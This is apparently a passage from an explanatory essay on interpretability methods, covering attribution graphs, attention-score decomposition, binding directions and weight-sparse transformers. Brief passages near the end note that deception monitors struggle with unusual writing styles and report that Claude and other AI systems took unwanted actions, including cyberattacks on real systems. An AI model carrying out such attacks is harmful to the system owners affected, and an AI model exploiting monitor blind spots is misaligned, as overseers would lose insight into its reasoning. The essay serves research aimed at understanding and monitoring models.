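The features in these graphs come from a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse substitute for the model's MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, and about 235 of them were active on a typical token.

To draw the graph for one prompt, researchers take these steps:

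1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns, along with the numbers it uses to rescale its vectors.
2. Run a second version in which the transcoder replaces the MLPs, keeping the recorded values fixed.
3. Add a correction wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the original MLP. The second version now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
4. Calculate how much each feature contributes directly to every later feature and to the score of each likely next token.
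5. Remove the nodes and edges that matter least to the output.

The nodes of the graph are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the corrections and the likely next tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the strength

edge(s → t) = a_s · w(s → t)

Here a_s is the source's activation, and w is the sum over all direct routes from s to t, through the residual stream and through the attention heads, whose patterns are fixed. Because the patterns are fixed, a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. For example, a feature with incoming edges of 3.6, 0.4 and −1 has an input of 3, and it is active if 3 exceeds its threshold.

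Removing the least important nodes typically makes the graph ten times smaller and loses about 20% of the behaviour it explains. The smaller graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues group similar features by hand.

These graphs can show stored relations. The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Its graph shows two paths, which a list of the same features wouldn't show. One leads from "plays" and "sport" to features that make the name of any sport more likely. The other leads from features for Michael Jordan to features for basketball, which raise the score of "basketball" and lower that of "football". When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed either the "sport" features or the Jordan features, the score of "basketball" changed a lot, but the other group of features changed much less.

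Arithmetic gives a more exact test. Haiku answers 36 + 59 with separate paths for the approximate size of the sum and for its last digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which keeps the tens digit and has the last digit of 9 + 9. However, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91 instead of 92, which would have had the last digit of 6 + 6. The graph had the right paths but wasn't enough to fully predict the effect of changing one.

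### What an edge means

Suppose a model reads "The duck is perched on the capybara. The animal on top is the" and continues with "duck". Its attribution graph would probably have a strong edge from a "duck" feature in the first sentence to a feature that makes the model output "duck".

Now suppose the prompt is "The capybara is perched on the duck. The animal underneath is the". The right answer is again "duck", and the graph could have the same edge, even though the duck is now underneath instead of on top. So the edge means that the "duck" feature contributed to the answer, not that the duck is on top.

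An edge between the two animals would not show which one is on top either. Information in these models moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so in "The duck is perched on the capybara" the edge could run only from the duck to the capybara. In "The capybara is underneath the duck" it could run only from the capybara to the duck, although the duck is on top in both. Fodor and Pylyshyn drew this distinction between causal connections and the structure of a thought.

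The graph also leaves out the step in which the model determines which animal to name. An edge's strength depends partly on attention, so if the last token of the first prompt attends mostly to "duck", the edge from "duck" is much stronger than the one from "capybara". The model used the relation between the animals to calculate those attention weights, but the graph treats them as fixed. Ameisen and colleagues say their graphs account for the information that moves between tokens but not for why the model moved it.

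Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show that the model chose "Sally" because the word came after "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph similarly traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, without showing how the model picked the option with 1945. They found many cases in which this gap made their graphs "essentially useless". They also kept the attention patterns fixed when they changed features, so their interventions have the same gap.

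Fixing attention is especially costly for pairings. A transcoder feature adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose we want one feature that is active for the pairs duck–capybara and hen–goat, but not for duck–goat or hen–capybara. This is impossible in one step, because

input(duck, capybara) + input(hen, goat) = input(duck, goat) + input(hen, capybara)

If both inputs on the left exceed the threshold, at least one on the right must too. Ameisen and colleagues give the same argument for addition, where a feature that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model therefore needs intermediate features for particular combinations. An attention score multiplies its two inputs instead of adding them, so one head can give a high score to only the two correct pairs. An account that doesn't include how attention scores arise therefore omits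 the part of a transformer best suited to matching one item with another.

### Why a head attends to a token

Kamath and colleagues filled much of this gap by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features. If the vectors at two tokens are sums of features, then the score that position i gives to position j is

score(i, j) = Σ a_q a_k (v_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K v_k) + other terms

The sum covers every pairing of a feature q at position i with a feature k at position j. Each a is a feature's strength, and each v is its direction. The other terms come from constants and from whatever the features don't capture.

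Suppose a model reads "The duck is perched on the capybara. The animal underneath is the", and the last token has a feature for "looking for the animal underneath", with strength 3. Both animals have a general "animal" feature of strength 4, and the capybara also has a feature for "comes after 'perched on'" of strength 2. With invented weights of 0.1 and 0.5, the scores are:

| Pair of features | Score for "duck" | Score for "capybara" |
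|---|---|---|
| Looking for the animal underneath, animal | 3 × 4 × 0.1 = 1.2 | 3 × 4 × 0.1 = 1.2 |
| Looking for the animal underneath, comes after "perched on" | 0 | 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3 |
| Total | 1.2 | 4.2 |

If we ignore the other tokens, the softmax turns these totals into shares of about 0.05 for the duck and 0.95 for the capybara. The difference comes from the second row. As the circuits reply requires, the weight of 0.5 stores a rule about what "perched on" means, and the feature at "capybara" records which animal the rule applies to in this sentence.

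But it works only if the feature dictionary contains a feature for the role, here an echo feature. If the model marks the capybara with an identifier that isn't in the dictionary, the 3 points will appear among the unexplained terms.

Kamath and colleagues applied the method to "Aunt Sally" and found two steps. First, heads at "Sally" attend to "Aunt" because a feature for first names there matches a feature for titles that precede names. These heads copy to "Sally" the information that it is an aunt's name. Later, heads at the second "Aunt" attend to "Sally" because it has features both for names in general and for names of aunts or uncles. Kamath and colleagues then removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only from the calculation of attention scores in the relevant heads. Although "Sally" was still in the prompt, Haiku stopped repeating it and predicted common names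 for aunts instead.

They had to make this change in 3% to 10% of the model's heads. They suspect that when some heads stop attending to a token, later heads compensate. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many edits to get the same effect.

Kamath and colleagues' most informative case for relations is a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. Haiku answers "Yes", but answers "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". In both graphs, strong edges lead from fairly similar features at "banana" to the features that determine the answer, so the edges alone don't explain the difference. Different heads carry these edges, with one set attending to "banana" when the colour fits and the other when it doesn't. When they replaced "yellow" with "red" only in what these heads use to calculate their attention, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

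The relation between bananas and yellow is stored in the weights that match the two features, and the result for this question is in the attention patterns. A graph that combined all the heads into one edge would hide both. The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, although the researchers don't yet know how many kinds of agreement these heads can detect.

The method explains attention scores better than it explains attention patterns. The share of a head's attention that goes to the duck also depends on the scores of all the other tokens, and researchers still have to look through these by hand. The analysis of "Aunt Sally" also left out position, which would matter if the text mentioned two aunts. Kamath and colleagues list entity binding as future work, so their examples don't include a case like the duck and the capybara.

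### Separating order from identity

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, did study binding, with a method that needs no feature list. They compare query–key pairs that match in some respect with pairs that do not:

ΔC = average of qkᵀ for matching pairs − average of qkᵀ for non-matching pairs

Here q is a query and k is a key. Suppose each has two coordinates. The first is +1 for the first pair in a text and −1 for the second, and the other records something unrelated. If q and k match in order, the product of their first coordinates is always 1, and if they don't, it is always −1. The product of their second coordinates has the same average, c, in both cases. The difference is therefore

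ΔC = [1 0; 0 c] − [−1 0; 0 c] = [2 0; 0 0]

Only the coordinate for order remains. In a real head, where the information is spread over many coordinates, singular value decomposition finds the directions that ΔC uses. Lee and colleagues checked the method on small attention heads trained on data with a known structure. The method recovered the right number of dimensions for each variable when the head had room for both. When the head didn't have room, it stored the variables in overlapping directions, and the method couldn't separate them cleanly.

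They then gave Llama 3.1-8B texts that place nine objects in nine boxes and asked which box held a given object, such as the jam. To find the directions for order, they compared the box in the right place in the list with the other boxes. To find the directions for the object's identity, they copied each text and replaced the jam with another object, such as a pen, in both the list and the question. They then compared the jam's box in the original with the same box in the copy. Order and identity correspond to the positional and lexical mechanisms that Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found.

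Nine heads attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time. In these heads, order usually took up two or three dimensions and identity took up nine or ten. Swapping either the order part or the identity part of two boxes' keys moved some of the attention from the correct box to the other one. Swapping both parts moved most of it, while swapping random parts of the same size had almost no effect. Lee and colleagues tested order with questions about objects they hadn't used to find the directions, so the code for order isn't specific to particular objects.

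This is a more precise account of binding than an attribution graph, since it shows which parts of the queries and keys pair an object with its box. But the experiments measured the interventions' effect on attention, not on the model's final answer. Part of the attention scores also remained unexplained, and researchers have to know which relation they are looking for before they can decide which pairs match. To study "who is deceiving whom", they would need many texts in which they already knew the answer.

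### Reading circuits from weights alone

Each of these diagrams describes one prompt or one kind of prompt. The circuits reply would be stronger if researchers could draw a single diagram from the weights that worked for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried this using V, the part of the connection between two features that stays the same across prompts. V measures how closely the direction one feature writes matches the direction the other reads.

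The trouble is interference. Millions of features share the residual stream, so almost all of them have some connection, and two that are never active together can have a strong one. For a feature that makes the model name a game, many of the largest values of V led to features with no clear relation to games. Ameisen and colleagues got better results by weighting each connection by how often the two features are active together:

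adjusted V = V × average(a_s a_t) / average(a_t)

If "duck" and "say a game name" are never active together, their adjusted connection is zero, however large V is. But the averages come from activations, so the diagram no longer depends on weights alone. The adjustment also makes some extremely small weights look important, and it leaves out every connection that runs through attention. The adjustment worked best on a narrow subject, when Ameisen and colleagues included only features active on two-digit addition and most of the connections made sense.

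The fourth premise of the circuits reply was that researchers can read circuits once they understand the features at both ends. In an ordinary model, interference makes this premise false, or at least makes circuits much harder to read than it suggests.

### A circuit that tracks a variable

Another approach is to train a model to have few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed everything outside it at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. Removing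 a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on its task.

One task requires the model to remember what type of value a variable has. The program starts in one of two ways:

current = set()

current = ""

The first makes "current" an empty set and the second makes it an empty string. Later the program mentions "current" again, and the model has to continue with ".add" for a set or "+=" for a string. Gao and colleagues believe that the model uses two attention heads:

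1. A head in layer 4 attends to recent tokens. At "set()", it copies in the name "current", so the vector at "set()" now contains both the type and the name of the variable that has it.
2. A head in layer 6 is active at the later "current". It looks for an earlier token that contains the same name, finds "set()", and copies the type to the end of the text. The model continues with ".add".

This is similar to the induction circuit, in which one head also records the previous token and another searches for it. The division between weights and state is easy to see:

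| Head | Fixed weights | State for this program |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | Copy the name of a recent variable | "current" is recorded at "set()" |
| Layer 6 | Find the token with the same name and copy its type | The last token attends to "set()" and receives the type "set" |

If the program starts with an empty string instead, the middle column stays the same and the right-hand column changes. The weights contain the procedure for looking up a variable's type, but they don't show what type "current" has. A list of active features might show "current" and "set" at the same token, but not that a later head uses the first to find the second.

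The evidence for this circuit is weaker than for some of the others. Gao and colleagues inferred it by inspecting the connections. They call it only partly interpretable and think it may be hard to understand without data from the task. The circuit uses seven channels within the two heads, and 100 connections link these to the rest of the model. The variable also had the same name throughout, so the task doesn't show whether the circuit would work for other names or distinguish between two variables.

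Researchers can use a better-understood diagram to predict a model's mistakes, as Gao and colleagues did with their circuit for nested lists. To decide whether a list is inside another list, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. A feature called "nesting depth" in a list of active features would have given no reason to expect the mistake.

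*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies this approach to single weights. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be interpreted individually, which isn't true of ordinary models. But weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match frontier models. They also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned maps between the two sets of activations. Changing the "type of quotation mark" signal in one sparse model made the ordinary model paired with it much more likely to close a string with the wrong kind of mark. This suggests that sparse circuits can help to explain ordinary models, but Gao and colleagues call the result preliminary.

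### Substitutes that work differently

A substitute can match a model's outputs but compute them differently, just as the Clock and Pizza networks both add correctly by different methods. This is a serious objection to attribution graphs, which describe a model with a transcoder in place of its MLPs. Without corrections, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model gave the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts, all of which the original got right without being very confident. With corrections, the outputs always match, but only because the corrections force them to.

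Ameisen and colleagues describe a case in which the replacement model's mechanism may differ from the original model's. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark activating each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder replaces this chain with features in the first layer. Its graph is easier to read, but if the original model passes the signal back and forth between these features, the graph shows the wrong path from Copenhagen to Denmark.

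Researchers can test the substitute's predictions on the original model instead of taking them on trust. Ameisen and colleagues compared how strongly one feature influenced another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model, and found a correlation of 0.72. When they made the same changes to the activations of both models, the directions of the effects one layer later had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. The differences then grew considerably from layer to layer, so a short path in an attribution graph deserves more trust than a long one. Most of their tests on particular circuits were also fairly coarse, because the researchers changed whole groups of features and chose the layers where the change had the most effect.

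This reply is least helpful for unusual prompts. Haiku refused a request for malware that was disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, but almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were corrections, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised the request. A monitor for deception would have the same problem with any style of writing that was rare in the transcoder's training data.

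### Explaining the graph and explaining the computation

Bushnaq and colleagues also object that explaining an attribution graph is not the same as explaining the computational graph, meaning the operations the network performs. They point out that methods such as transcoders replace parts of the network with functions of a different form, so it is hard to relate the resulting account to the network's parameters. This makes it hard to know which weights to edit, or to predict what the network will do on a different kind of text.

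The second problem can arise even if every number in an attribution graph is right, because the graph describes what happened on one prompt, and many different rules could have produced it. Given "The duck is perched on the capybara", two models might both correctly identify the capybara as the animal underneath. One selects the animal that comes after "perched on", and the other selects the most recent animal in the text. If both give the capybara an attention share of 0.9 and all their features and edges are the same, they have the same attribution graph. But given "The duck is perched on the capybara, next to a hen", the second model would identify the hen as the animal underneath.

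A defender can accept this and supplement the graph with more information. The method of Kamath and colleagues would probably distinguish these two models, because their attention scores would come from different pairs of features. Comparing graphs for several prompts would also help. For some purposes, one prompt is enough. To find out why a model lied on a particular occasion, an investigator needs an account of that occasion, including its prompt-specific bindings, more than a general theory of the network.

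Bushnaq and colleagues draw attribution graphs with parameter components as nodes, which has the advantage that each node is part of the network's own weights. But a graph for one prompt still records only one computation, so the rule still has to be tested on other prompts.

### A change of priorities

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which had developed attribution graphs, announced that fully explaining a network's mechanisms was no longer its main goal. Over the past year, the team had moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards research that describes models at other levels of abstraction (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and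 colleagues, 2025).

Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers can learn less from reading it and need monitors that inspect activations directly more than before. Claude and other AI systems have also taken unwanted actions, including cyberattacks on real systems, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

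These reasons suggest that researchers are not producing complete circuit diagrams fast enough for safety teams to rely on them, though circuits may still contain relations.
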